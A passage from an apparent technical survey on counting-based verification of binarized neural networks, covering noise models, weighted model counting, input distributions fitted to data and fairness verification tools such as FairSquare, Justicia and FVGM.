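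In principle, DeWeight's conversion could extend these certificates to weighted counts. The conditions it adds are easy to write as clauses without further variables. For example, the chain a1 ∨ (a2 ∧ a3) becomes (a1 ∨ a2) and (a1 ∨ a3), and requiring the chain to hold whenever x is on adds ¬x to each clause. The certified counter could count the enlarged formula like any other. Someone would still have to check the conversion and the final division by the denominators, but both are simple compared with the counting.

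Speed may be the main difficulty. With weights given to one decimal place, 100 input bits would need about 244 helper bits on average, and the counter's random XOR constraints would have to cover those too.

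## How can noise around a known input be written as weights?

Noise around a known input, such as a particular test image, is easier to describe than the distribution of all possible images. The engineer only needs weights for the ways a sensor might corrupt that one image, whereas weighting all possible images requires knowing how often each kind occurs.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a probability density to describe the perturbations around a clean input, for networks with real-valued inputs. The network's probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation does not make it misclassify the input. Mangal, Nori and Orso give a reason for preferring such a definition in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*: it might be reasonable to call a network robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs.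 For a BNN, a perturbation is a set of flipped bits, and the weights describe how likely each set is.

### Balls and shells

The usual robustness count allows up to k flipped pixels and gives every permitted image the same weight. The permitted images form a ball around the known image, made up of shells that each contain all the images with the same number of flips.

Giving equal weight to every image in a ball around the input is also a noise model, but an odd one, because a sensor with this noise would almost always flip the maximum number of pixels the ball allows. Of the 79,375,496 images within five flips of a 100-pixel image, 95% are exactly five flips away and only 100 are one flip away. With 784 pixels, 99.4% are exactly five flips away.

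### NPAQ's robustness study

Baluta and colleagues drew 30 test images at random and wrote one formula for each combination of image, network and number of flips. The table shows the average percentage of misclassified images. If NPAQ ran out of time on some formulas, the number in brackets shows how many of the 30 it solved.

| Neurons in each block | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
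|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.10 | 16.47 | 17.48 | 22.27 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63 | 21.74 | 23.69 | 27.91 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25 | 14.85 | 16.28 | 24.04 (26) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15 | 16.03 (29) | 21.17 (26) | 38.70 (13) |

Only the figures for up to two flips cover a ball. For the 100-neuron network, the average count in that ball is 561 out of 5,051 images, or 11.1%. At three flips, the count is 26,631. Dividing it by the 161,700 images in the shell gives the reported 16.47%. Dividing it by the 166,751 images in the ball would give 15.97%. The percentages for four and five flips also match their shells.

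The property as printed allows "at most k" flips, so the later counts may include the inner shells even though the denominators don't. Subtracting the inner counts would lower the three percentages to 16.1%, 16.8% and 21.4%, which makes little difference to what follows.

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the 100-neuron network has the fewest adversarial inputs of the four networks at every distance, but in their figures the network with blocks of 100 and 50 has fewer at up to two, three and four flips. They also say that the largest network has the most, which is true only at five flips, where its average comes from 13 images. The hard formulas may well belong to unusual images, so this average is difficult to compare with the others.

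They also used the two-flip ball to test adversarial training, which adds deliberately perturbed images to the training data. They applied two versions of it to all four networks and counted the misclassified images after one and five epochs. The original network had fewer than the retrained one in 11 of the 16 comparisons, and they take this as support for an earlier suggestion that plain BNNs are more robust. This evidence is weak, because if each comparison were a coin toss, 11 or more would favour the original networks about one time in ten, and the 16 comparisons involve only four original networks.

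### Independent flips

A simple model of sensor noise flips each pixel independently with probability p. Literal weights can express this directly. For each pixel, the literal that agrees with the known image gets weight 1 − p, and the opposite literal gets weight p.

An image with k flips then has weight p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), whichever pixels changed. As with images sorted by their number of lit pixels, the engineer can therefore count each shell without weights and multiply afterwards. If f_k is the violating share of shell k, the probability of a violation is

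the sum over k of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × f_k,

where C(n, k) is the number of images in the shell.

Shell counts avoid the difficulties of weighted counters. At p = 0.01, each flip divides an image's weight by 99, which creates a huge tilt for WeightMC, and DeWeight would need seven helper bits per pixel, or 700 in total. The shell counts need neither weights nor helper bits, and the engineer can reuse them for every value of p. The condition "exactly k flips" also suits the counter that Yang, Tan and colleagues describe in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025). The literal for a flip is the pixel's variable if the pixel was dark and the variable's negation if it was lit, so the number of flips is a sum of literals, like the input to a neuron.

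The table applies the formula to the 100-neuron network at p = 0.01.

| Flips | Images | Probability at p = 0.01 | Violating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36.6% | 0, by assumption |
| 1 | 100 | 37.0% | not reported |
| 2 | 4,950 | 18.5% | not reported |
| 3 | 161,700 | 6.1% | 16.47% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 1.5% | 17.48% |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.3% | 22.27% |

The shells at three, four and five flips add 1.3 percentage points to the total. The inner shells' contribution depends on how many of the 561 violations are at one flip and how many are at two. The total is 3.4% if all of them are at two flips, and 7.5% if the violating share is the same at both distances. If flipping any one pixel caused an error, the total would be 40%, but a network that sensitive would probably have far more than 561 violations within two flips.

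At this noise level, one violating image at a distance of one flip weighs as much as 99 at two flips. The number of violating images at one flip is therefore the most important number, but a count over the whole two-flip ball doesn't give it separately. It is also the easiest to find, since it would only require running the network on the 100 images with one flip.

The range of 3.4% to 7.5% assumes that the network classifies the unperturbed image correctly, and it uses violating shares averaged over 30 images. Because the formula is linear in f_k, using averages gives the average error rate of those 30 images. The error rate for a particular image may be much higher or lower.

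### Different noise levels

Beverland, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Fail fast*, use the same formula to study error correction in quantum computers. Their bits mark faults in a circuit, and f_k is the share of k-fault patterns that the error-correcting procedure fails to repair. They point out that leaving out some shells lowers the result by at most the total probability of those shells. For the 100-neuron network, the uncounted images with more than five flips can therefore add at most their total probability.

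| p | Result if all 561 violations are at two flips | Result if shares at one and two flips are equal | Most that further shells could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 1.1% | almost nothing |
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 7.5% | 0.05 points |
| 0.02 | 8.5% | 11.4% | 1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 10.3% | 10.7% | 38 points |

When noise is rare, the result depends almost entirely on single flips, and the two assumptions about them give results that differ by a factor of 20. At p = 0.05, single flips hardly matter, but the average image has five flips and many have more, so the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 49%. Beverland and colleagues fill in missing shells by fitting a smooth curve to the known values of f_k. This worked for all the quantum systems they studied, but someone would have to check that BNNs behave as regularly. A fitted curve also has no (ε, δ) guarantee.

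If every shell estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, so is their weighted total, because no term is negative. The failure probabilities add up, however, so each of four counts needs δ = 0.05 to keep the total failure probability at 0.2. It is also better to count each shell directly than to subtract one approximate ball count from another, because the difference between two estimates can have a much larger relative error than either estimate.

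Some pixels may be noisier than others. Beverland and colleagues handle unequal fault probabilities by duplicating the more likely faults. If an ordinary pixel flips with probability 0.01, a pixel that flips twice as often gets two noise bits, each on with probability 0.01, and flips when exactly one of them is on. It then flips with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198 rather than 0.02, a negligible error when noise is rare. Alternatively, the engineer can divide the pixels into a noisy group and a quiet group and run a separate count for each combination of the number of flips in one group and the number in the other. This is exact, but covering up to five flips in total takes 21 counts instead of six.

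### Images that are wrong before any flip

A network with 76% accuracy would misclassify about seven of 30 random test images without any noise. If the property compares the network's answer with the true label, those images violate it at zero flips, and at p = 0.01 they would add almost nine percentage points to the error rate. Most images within two flips of a misclassified one are probably misclassified too, which would raise the rate further, so NPAQ's 11.10% makes it unlikely that so many of its images were misclassified without noise.

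This effect dominates the results in *BDD4BNN* (2021), which presents a forerunner of BNNQuanalyst that counts exactly with decision diagrams. The paper tests ten images, one per digit. Before any flip, four networks misclassified four, six, three and one of the ten. Within two flips, the average shares of misclassified images were 36%, 45%, 28% and 9%. These percentages seem to measure ordinary accuracy more than sensitivity to noise. Counting changes from the network's own answer on the clean image would measure the effect of the noise itself.

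The comparison with NPAQ in *BDD4BNN* also raises doubts about both tools. Only 89 of NPAQ's 115 estimates were within its tolerance of the exact counts. Its guarantee permits about 23 failures, so 26 doesn't clearly violate it, but ApproxMC is usually far more accurate than this. Some of the supposedly exact figures can't be right. For one network, the paper reports that 97% of images within four flips are misclassified, averaged over the nine test images that NPAQ could handle. Yet its results on safe distances show that for at least three of those nine, at most 3% are misclassified, so the average can't exceed 68%. For the smaller balls, running the network on all 5,051 images would show which tool is right.

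An image's safe distance is the largest number of flips within which there are no violations. The error rate under noise is at most the probability that noise flips more pixels than this. One network with 784 inputs had no violations within six flips for eight of the ten images. If each pixel flips with probability p = 0.001, the error rate for those eight images is at most about 0.002%. At p = 0.01, an image has 7.8 flips on average, and the upper limit rises to about two thirds.

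### An error rate as a ratio of two counts

Sometimes the question is how often the network fails given that the input lies in a ball B. The answer is a conditional probability,

W(V ∩ B) / W(B).

When the noise is centred on the known image, W(B) is often close to 1. At p = 0.01, the five-flip ball around a 100-pixel image has probability 99.95%, so dividing by W(B) barely changes the result.

The experiments by Dudek and colleagues use weights, such as 2/3 for every pixel, that aren't centred on the test image. With that weight, the images exactly five flips from a digit with 15 lit pixels have a total probability of about 8.4 × 10^-35. If 22% of that probability is on misclassified images, DeWeight would report 1.9 × 10^-35 rather than 0.22. The values between about 10^-50 and 10^-22 in their plots are joint probabilities of this kind, not error rates.

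Dividing by W(B) produces an error rate, but the uncentred weights still make some flips count more than others. At 2/3, turning a dark pixel on doubles an image's weight, while turning a lit pixel off halves it. Images in which all five flips turn dark pixels on make up about 80% of the shell's weight, compared with 44% under equal weights. To model sensor noise with DeWeight, the engineer would have to set the weights separately for each test image.

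As with unweighted counts, estimating both parts of the ratio widens the tolerance from a factor of 1.8 to 3.24. If the pixels are independent, a short program can avoid this by computing W(B) exactly. It goes through the pixels one at a time and updates the probability of having seen zero, one, two or more differences. Only the violations then need approximate counting, so the ratio keeps the original tolerance.

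### Bursts and covered pixels

Real noise often affects neighbouring bits together. Research on faults in a network's stored values, rather than its inputs, distinguishes isolated errors from grouped ones. *SANAI* (2026) flips each stored bit independently but also mentions tests with bursts, and *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2020) compares single-bit with multiple-bit faults in BNNs. Memory that holds an input, such as a camera image, could presumably fail in the same ways.

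Shell counts are sufficient only if the probability of an image depends only on the number of flips. Suppose instead that 20% of 100-pixel images have one burst of noise, which flips five consecutive pixels in reading order, and the rest are unchanged. The average number of flips is one, as with independent flips at p = 0.01. But only 96 bursts are possible, and the violating share of 22.27% is for all 75 million images with five flips. The network could fail on none of the 96 or on all of them, so the error rate could be anything from 0% to 20%.

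Literal weights on the pixels can't express a burst, because they make the pixels independent. The engineer can instead add variables for the causes of the noise. One bit, which is 1 with probability 0.2, decides whether a burst happens. Seven more bits choose its starting point, with a constraint to exclude the 32 unused codes. The formula then computes each pixel from the known image and these bits. For bursts alone, it is easier to run the network on all 97 possible images. The counter becomes useful when pixels can also flip independently, because there are then too many possible images to run one by one.

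The sampling set must then consist of the causes of the noise, such as the positions of a patch, rather than the pixels. A black 3 × 3 patch can cover a 10 × 10 image in 64 positions, but the image stays the same wherever the patch covers only pixels that are already black. Each of those positions has to be counted separately to give the unchanged image its full probability, because counting distinct images would give them all together the weight of a single position.

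*BDD4BNN* comes close to modelling covered pixels by letting some pixels take any value while the others stay fixed. In one example, the top row of a 28 × 28 image is free, which allows 2^28 images, and the tool finds small sets of pixel values that force the network to classify a 1 as a 2 or a 5. If the pixels are weighted independently, the product of the probabilities of the values in such a set gives a quick lower limit on the error rate. However, equal weights on the free row describe random static, not a strip of tape over the lens, which would make the whole row dark.

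### Networks with more than two values

Quantized networks store numbers with a few bits each, so their inputs are also countable. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues present VerQ2, which they describe as the first tool to count violations in quantized networks with more than binary precision. Their networks use eight-bit numbers in steps of 1/16. VerQ2 follows every feasible path through the network, where a path specifies whether each neuron outputs zero, its maximum or something in between. It turns each path into a set of integer inequalities and counts their solutions. Its robustness measure is the fraction of inputs in a region that the network classifies correctly.

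In one example, networks A and B detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. Two of one patient's measurements can each take any of 33 values while the others stay fixed, giving 1,089 possible inputs. A misclassifies 12 of these inputs and B misclassifies 273. But across 11 such regions, B is more robust on average, at 95.4% compared with 90.4% for A. Both comparisons give large and small measurement errors the same weight, although small errors are usually more common.

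Weights on individual bits are a poor way to correct this. In the usual two's-complement code, 0 and −1/16 are neighbouring values but differ in all eight bits, so a small error can look like a large one. Each value of a measurement needs its own weight. VerQ2 finds misclassified inputs one at a time, so it could easily add up their weights instead of counting them.

Listing inputs one at a time is slow when there are many violations. VerQ2 reached an exact answer within 30 minutes in 119 of 160 tests with 11 of the 22 measurements perturbed, and 114 of those 119 had no violations. For the other 41 tests, it could report only a minimum number of violations, such as 10,179 in a region of 3.9 billion inputs. With weights, the violations found would still give a lower limit on the error rate, but a few likely inputs that VerQ2 had not found could account for most of that rate.

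## How can the distribution of real data be written as weights?

A failure rate over all inputs requires weights that describe the distribution of those inputs, rather than a sensor's noise around one image. The engineer usually has only a sample to fit these weights to, such as the 60,000 MNIST digits or the 48,842 census records. The simplest fit uses only the frequency of each bit. Richer fits also include dependencies between bits, which adds variables to the counting problem.

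### One frequency per bit

The engineer measures how often each bit is on in the data and uses that share as the weight of that bit's positive literal. For digits, this removes the crudest fault of uniform weights. Pixels in the corners are now almost always dark and pixels in the middle are often lit, so the average number of lit pixels matches the data exactly. The method needs only one number per pixel, or 100 numbers for an image of 100 pixels.

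The pixels remain independent, though, so the weights don't capture strokes. Suppose half of all images have ten lit pixels down the left edge and the other half have ten down the right edge. Each of these 20 pixels is lit half the time, so independent weights make all 2^20 patterns equally likely. The two patterns that occur in the data get a combined probability of about one in 524,000.

Independent bit weights can give the wrong probabilities even for a single attribute if it takes up several bits. For example, an attribute might have three equally common values, coded 00, 01 and 10. Each bit is then on in a third of the records. Independent weights give the three codes probabilities of 4/9, 2/9 and 2/9, and the unused code 11 gets the remaining 1/9. Excluding the unused code changes the probabilities to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but each should be 1/3.

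The engineer can easily avoid this error by giving the attribute one bit per value and requiring exactly one of them to be on. Each bit has a weight equal to its value's share when it is on, and a weight of 1 when it is off. The weight of a record is then the product of its values' shares, which is correct if the attributes are independent, but in real records they aren't.

### Two bits that usually agree

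Suppose x1 is a fair coin and x2 copies it 90% of the time. Each bit is on half the time, so fitting independent weights to any amount of data gives one half for both.

| x1 | x2 | True probability | Probability under independent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If a network breaks a rule whenever the two bits differ, the true probability of a violation is 0.1, but the weighted count gives 0.5. Collecting more data won't correct this, because the frequencies of both bits are already exact.

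One more variable repairs the model. Let c be a coin that is on with probability 0.1, and add the condition

x2 ↔ (x1 XOR c),

which makes x2 differ from x1 exactly when c is on. The coins x1 and c are independent, so literal weights describe them correctly, and x2 no longer needs a weight of its own. A weighted count over x1 and c gives 0.1.

DeWeight's conversion into extra solutions works here too. The coin c gets one solution when it is on and nine when it is off, and x1 gets one either way. That makes 20 solutions, two of which violate the rule.

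### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network applies this idea to many variables. It is a graph with arrows between the variables and a table for each variable. The table lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The probability of a whole input is the product of the table entries that apply to it.

Sang, Beame and Kautz showed in 2005 how to hand such a network to a weighted counter, and Chavira and Darwiche developed the approach further in *On Probabilistic Inference by Weighted Model Counting* (2008). In the 2005 encoding, each row of a table has its own coin. If Q is on with probability 0.6 when P is on and 0.3 when P is off, the engineer adds a coin c1 with probability 0.6, a coin c0 with probability 0.3, and the condition

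Q ↔ (P ∧ c1) ∨ (¬P ∧ c0).

For each value of P, only one coin matters. The other can land either way, and its two probabilities add up to 1, so it doesn't change the total.

These numbers come from a small example in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022). The classifier accepts a person if P + Q + R − S ≥ 2, where P marks membership of a group. This is the same as a BNN neuron that is on when at least three of the literals P, Q, R and ¬S are true. R is true with probability 0.5 and S with probability 0.3. If Q is true with probability 0.4 for everyone, the classifier accepts 55% of the group and 14% of other people. If Q depends on P as above, it accepts 65% and 11%.

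Suppose a third of all people belong to the group. Then Q has an overall frequency of 0.4 in both populations, so an engineer who looked only at single-bit frequencies couldn't tell them apart.

The table for a bit with k parents has 2^k rows, so it grows quickly. With ten parents it has 1,024 rows, and the census data would provide an average of 48 records per row. A probability near one half, estimated from 48 records, has a standard error of about seven percentage points. An engineer therefore has to leave out most of the possible arrows, which loses some real dependence between bits.

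The extra work for the counter can be moderate. If the probabilities in a table have a common denominator, its rows can share helper bits in DeWeight's conversion, because only one row applies to any given input. For 100 pixels that each depend on one neighbour, with probabilities to one decimal place, 400 helper bits are enough, compared with about 244 for independent weights of the same precision.

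### FairSquare under three population models

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, tested how much these dependencies matter on real data, using the UCI Adult income dataset. They trained 11 classifiers (four decision trees, four linear classifiers and three tiny neural networks) and added modified versions of two of them. Their tool, also called FairSquare, then checked whether each classifier would predict high income for women at more than 85% of the rate for men.

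The answer depends on the distribution of people, called the population model. Three population models were fitted to the same data: one with independent attributes, a Bayesian network, and the same network with an added inequality between two attributes. The tool had 900 seconds for each problem.

| Population model | Fair | Unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attributes | 11 | 0 | 2 |
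| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Bayesian network with inequality | 5 | 5 | 3 |

All six classifiers that are unfair under the first Bayesian network are fair under independence. (The paper's text describes the largest decision tree as undecided under that network, but its results table and totals list the tree as unfair.)

None of the decision trees uses a person's sex. When the attributes are independent, women and men have the same distribution of all other attributes, so the trees must treat them alike and be judged fair. In the Bayesian networks, sex is correlated with attributes that the trees do use, and three of the four original trees are judged unfair.

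So the 11 favourable verdicts under independence are weak evidence of fairness, and for the trees they are no evidence. Albarghouthi and colleagues acknowledge that the independent model is sometimes trivial and use it as a baseline. They imagine that governing bodies might one day issue official population models for certifying automated decisions, which would at least stop a company from choosing a model under which its own classifier passes.

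FairSquare computes the probability of regions of real-valued inputs by filling them with boxes, rather than by counting Boolean solutions. But it also takes longer with a richer input model. For the largest tree, the main computation took 64 seconds with independent attributes, 179 with the Bayesian network and 484 with the added inequality.

### A separate set of frequencies for each group

Measuring the frequency of each bit separately in each group of people is simpler than building a full Bayesian network. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) takes this approach. It translates a classifier into a Boolean formula in which some variables are random with known probabilities and others describe the group. For a fixed group, the acceptance rate is a weighted count. The solver can also search for the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates.

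One example is a decision tree that grants health insurance based on fitness and income, but not age. With one set of frequencies for everybody, it accepts 43% of people under 40 and 43% of people over 40. With separate frequencies for the two age groups, it accepts 72% of the younger group and 18% of the older one, because fitness falls with age in this example.

Within each group, the attributes are still independent. In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues compared Justicia with a new tool, FVGM, which learns a Bayesian network from the data. They used synthetic populations for which they could calculate the right answer. They measured the acceptance rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured one, so 1 means equal treatment. These are the averages over 100 linear classifiers with five features.

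| Method | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.089 |
| FVGM, with a Bayesian network | 0.094 |
| Justicia, FairSquare and VeriFair | at least 0.233 |

VeriFair is a sampling tool from *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019). The three older tools made the classifiers look more than 2.5 times as fair as they were, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to ignored correlations between features.

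That explanation is probably right but incomplete. In these populations, the features are independent once a person's group is known, so separate frequencies for each group should have been enough for Justicia. The missing correlations may come from the encoding, which turns each number into several bits. These bits depend on each other even within a group, like the two bits of the three-valued attribute above.

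FVGM was also the fastest of the four. It solved all 100 problems that Ghosh and colleagues built from five real datasets, while Justicia timed out on about 20 and FairSquare solved at most five. But its worst-case running time doubles with every variable in the Bayesian network, and it works only for linear classifiers, so a BNN with hidden layers needs a general counter.

### Coins and circuits

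A Bayesian network is one way of turning independent coins into correlated bits. Any other Boolean circuit that does so can serve as an input model too. The engineer joins the circuit to the network and the rule, gives the coins their weights, and counts over the coins. If G(c) is the input that the circuit produces from the coins c, then

W(F) = the probability that G(c) lies in V.

The sampling set has to be the coins, not the input bits, just as it had to be the causes of noise in the previous section. If all m coins are fair, the engineer doesn't need a weighted counter. Dividing an ordinary count by 2^m gives the violation probability, with the counter's usual guarantee.

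FairSquare's population models are the real-valued version of this. One is a short program that draws an ethnicity score, a college rank and years of experience independently, then worsens the college rank by five places if the ethnicity score is above a threshold. A hiring rule that rewards a good college but does not use the ethnicity score failed a requirement that the hiring rate for minority applicants be at least 90% of the rate for others. The rule passed after Albarghouthi and colleagues changed it to give experience five times as much weight.

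For images, the circuit could be a second BNN trained to generate digits from random bits, since it translates into logic just as the classifier does. The combined formula would be larger and probably harder to count. The generator would also give most images a probability of zero. With 20 random bits, it could produce at most about a million different images, so a count of zero would prove only that none of those images violates the rule.

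Unlike counting tools, sampling tools don't require the generator to be written as a formula. Bastani and colleagues only need to run the population model, so they can use large generative networks unchanged.

### Noise around stored examples

An engineer can also skip the search for a formula that describes digits and use the digits themselves. In this input model, someone picks one of N stored images at random and flips each pixel with probability p. The violation probability is then

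(r1 + r2 + … + rN) / N,

where ri is the violation probability for noise around image i. Each ri comes from shell counts like those in the previous section, so the problem splits into many local counts of a kind that existing tools can handle.

NPAQ's robustness study reports an error rate of 3.4% to 7.5% for the 100-neuron network at p = 0.01. This rate is an average over 30 test images, so it also estimates the violation probability under a mixture of noise around those images.

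If the local rates vary between images with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the average over only 30 images estimates the rate for all digits with a standard error of 1.8 points. Using 1,000 images reduces the standard error to 0.3 points but requires 6,000 counts, at six shells per image. To keep the total failure probability at 0.2, each count would need a δ of about 0.00003. The counts can run in parallel, and the number of repetitions in each grows only with log(1/δ).

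The choice of p matters more. At p = 0, the result is the ordinary violation rate on the stored images. At p = 1/2, the noise erases the image completely, so every pattern is equally likely and the result for a rule about single inputs is the uniform fraction u. Between these values of p, the result changes smoothly. A standard method is to choose the p that gives a second set of real images the highest probability.

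This model keeps the strokes because every sample starts from a real digit. But flipping pixels poorly describes how digits differ from one another. Moving a vertical stroke of ten pixels one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels. At p = 0.01, that exact change has a probability of about 4 × 10^-41, so a slightly shifted digit is practically impossible under the model unless the store contains something close to it.

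The engineer can add shifts to the model. Allowing each image to move by up to one pixel in any direction gives nine versions of it and nine times as many counts. The stored images should be ones the network didn't see in training, since a network usually makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones.

For census records, random bit flips can turn a valid code into an unused one. Replacing an attribute's value with another valid value, chosen according to its frequency in the data, avoids this.

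### Probabilistic circuits

Probabilistic circuits are one family of machine-learning probability models that are flexible but still allow exact calculation. A circuit's leaves are simple distributions of single variables. A product node multiplies distributions over separate sets of variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables. *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits* (Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi, 2022) uses these circuits to search for discrimination.

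For the two bits that usually agree, the top of the circuit is a sum node with two branches, each with weight 0.5. In one branch, x1 is on, and x2 is on with probability 0.9. In the other, x1 is off, and x2 is on with probability 0.1. One pass through the circuit gives the probability of any partial description, such as "x2 is on".

Some Bayesian networks, including those whose graphs are close to a tree, can be compiled into probabilistic circuits. Selvam and colleagues prefer these circuits to the simpler naive Bayes model, which they consider too restrictive for most real data. Naive Bayes treats all features as independent once the class is known. Justicia uses separate frequencies for each group, which likewise treats features as independent within a group.

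To turn a probabilistic circuit into literal weights, the engineer replaces each sum node with coins that pick one of its branches. The number of coins therefore grows with the size of the circuit, and a model that fits images well may need a great many.

In Selvam and colleagues' work, the circuit covers both a person's attributes and the decision, so it is itself the classifier. Checking a separate BNN is harder because the set V is usually far too irregular for a single pass through the circuit to add up its probability. A counter still has to do most of the computation.

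### Features that are real numbers

A BNN receives numeric features such as age and income only after they have been divided into ranges. Weighted model integration avoids this step. For each way of satisfying the true-or-false conditions, it integrates a density over the numeric values that it allows, then adds up the integrals.

*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) gives an example with one bit A and two numbers x and y between 0 and 1. If A is on, x + y must be at most 1. The weight is x where x + y ≤ 1 and 1 elsewhere, and it is multiplied by y when A is off. The allowed inputs therefore fall into three regions, with weight x when A is on, xy when A is off and x + y ≤ 1, and y when A is off and x + y > 1.

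| Region | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| A on, x + y ≤ 1 | x | 1/6 |
| A off, x + y ≤ 1 | xy | 1/24 |
| A off, x + y > 1 | y | 1/3 |

The total is 13/24, so the probability that A is on is (1/6) / (13/24) = 4/13. If every variable is a bit, there are no integrals and the method is ordinary weighted counting.

To derive weights from data, Morettin and colleagues mostly use density estimation trees, which divide the records by a series of yes-or-no questions and assign a constant density to each final group. In one experiment, they fitted such a tree to data on 10,000 synthetic people and trained a small network to predict from working hours, experience and hourly wage whether a person earns more than $35,000. When the data included a wage penalty for women, the gap between women and men in the network's predictions widened sharply during training, although sex was not one of its inputs.

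They switched to a uniform distribution to test whether increasing one feature could ever lower the predicted income. They reasoned that this should never happen, whatever the population. For the network trained on data without the wage penalty, the requirement failed for hourly wage in about 20% of the input space. A uniform distribution suits such a rule because the aim is to find out whether the network has learned it, not how many people a failure would affect.

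The method is still limited to small problems. It has to consider every region in which the network behaves linearly, and integrating over a region becomes harder with each additional input. Morettin and colleagues tested it on a network with three inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, checking small neighbourhoods around 100 test points. For the largest neighbourhoods, the points that failed the check took an average of 46 minutes each, even with their best search strategy. Dividing each number into ranges and counting over bits is cruder but can handle far more inputs.

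### How far off can the result be?

Every input model is wrong to some extent. Let M be the input model and D the deployment distribution. The statistical distance d between them, also known as the total variation distance, again limits the error for every violation set V:

|M(V) − D(V)| ≤ d.

It equals half the sum of |M(x) − D(x)| over all inputs x.

For the two bits that usually agree, independent weights make the probability of each of the four patterns off by 0.2, so d is 0.4. They give the event "the bits differ" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, an error equal to this limit.

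The counter's error is a factor, while the error of the input model is an amount to add or subtract. If the counter returns an estimate c, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

c / (1 + ε) − d ≤ D(V) ≤ (1 + ε) × c + d.

The table shows what this means at ε = 0.8 for an input model with a distance of 0.05, which would be an excellent fit for images.

| Estimate | Range for the input model | Range for deployment |
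|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 0.12 to 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.0056 to 0.018 | 0 to 0.068 |
| 10^-6 | 5.6 × 10^-7 to 1.8 × 10^-6 | 0 to 0.050002 |

The counter's tolerance is the larger problem when violations are common, but it hardly matters when they are rare. If the estimated violation rate is one in a million, the guarantee is still only that the network fails on at most about 5% of real inputs, and a perfect counter would barely lower that bound.

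These are worst cases, and the error for a particular V may be much smaller than d. But the engineer often fits the input model to the same data that trained the network, and both are likely to be poor where the data are sparse. The network's failures may therefore be concentrated on the inputs whose probabilities are least certain, which could bring the error closer to d.

A guarantee for rare violations needs a limit on how much more likely any input is in deployment than under the input model. If that limit is a factor of r, then D(V) ≤ r × M(V). When M is uniform, this is the earlier bound based on the most likely input. With r = 10 and an estimate of one in a million, the failure rate is at most about one in 55,000 after allowing for the counter's tolerance. But r has to hold for every input, including unrecorded ones, and it can be very large. For the images with a stroke down one edge,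 r is 524,288 with independent weights.

### Can data confirm an input model?

An engineer can use real data to show that an input model is bad. Apart from sampling error, d is at least the difference between any event's frequency in the data and its probability under the model. The two bits agree in 90% of the records but in only 50% of the model's samples, so d is at least 0.4.

A more general test is to train a classifier to tell real inputs from samples from the model. If it is right with probability a on a fresh, equal mixture of the two, then d is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 90% means a distance of at least 0.8. At a distance of 0.05, even the best classifier is right only 52.5% of the time. A few thousand examples are enough to distinguish that accuracy from guessing, but only if the engineer's classifier is close to the best.

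Showing that a model is good is much harder. Suppose the model makes all 2^100 patterns equally likely, but in reality only a random half of them can occur. The distance between the two distributions is 0.5, but their samples look the same until some pattern repeats, which takes on the order of 2^50, or 10^15, samples. Without other information about the real distribution, no test can reliably detect the difference with fewer samples. Assuming that the real distribution has a simple structure makes the task easier, but then the result depends on that assumption.

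An engineer can't reliably detect very small distances between the model and the real distribution, even when they know which inputs to check. If the model leaves out a kind of input that occurs once in a million cases, a sample of 48,842 records has a 95% chance of containing no example of it.

An engineer can vary the input model and see how the result changes. Ghosh and colleagues (2022) replace one feature's distribution with a uniform one and measure how much the classifier's acceptance rate changes. For a classifier that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, changing the distribution of age had a larger effect for men than for women. An engineer with limited data would do well to model age carefully for this classifier. Agreement between several input models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. The two Bayesian networks in the FairSquare study, for example, have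 the same graph, so they leave out the same dependencies.

### Fitted weights and binarized networks

None of these studies combines a BNN with a distribution fitted to data. The counts on BNNs used equal weights or, in the DeWeight experiments, weights that did not come from data. FairSquare, Justicia and FVGM use distributions from data, but on decision trees, linear classifiers and very small networks with real-valued weights. Morettin and colleagues point out that NPAQ's method is limited to discrete systems, and their experiments use networks with real-valued weights.

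Justicia comes closest to joining the two. A linear classifier over bits is a single neuron with more general weights, and Justicia took about a second to analyse one for the Adult data. Ghosh and colleagues list extending it to deep networks among the next steps.

To test this directly, an engineer could use existing methods to fit a tree-shaped Bayesian network to the 48,842 census records, convert it into helper bits, and repeat NPAQ's fairness counts under these weights. The result could be compared with the figure from the simple check on the real records, with each person's sex changed. The counting would be the difficult part, because the weighted formulas DeWeight has solved so far probably all covered small neighbourhoods of test images. For digits, a mixture of noise around stored images needs only such neighbourhoods, so it is the most practical input model with current tools.

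## When is sampling, or another kind of verifier, the better choice?

An engineer who has recorded real inputs can estimate the failure rate by running the network on them and counting the violations. This requires no formula for the network or the input distribution, and the data already contain the dependencies between pixels or attributes that are hard to express as weights.

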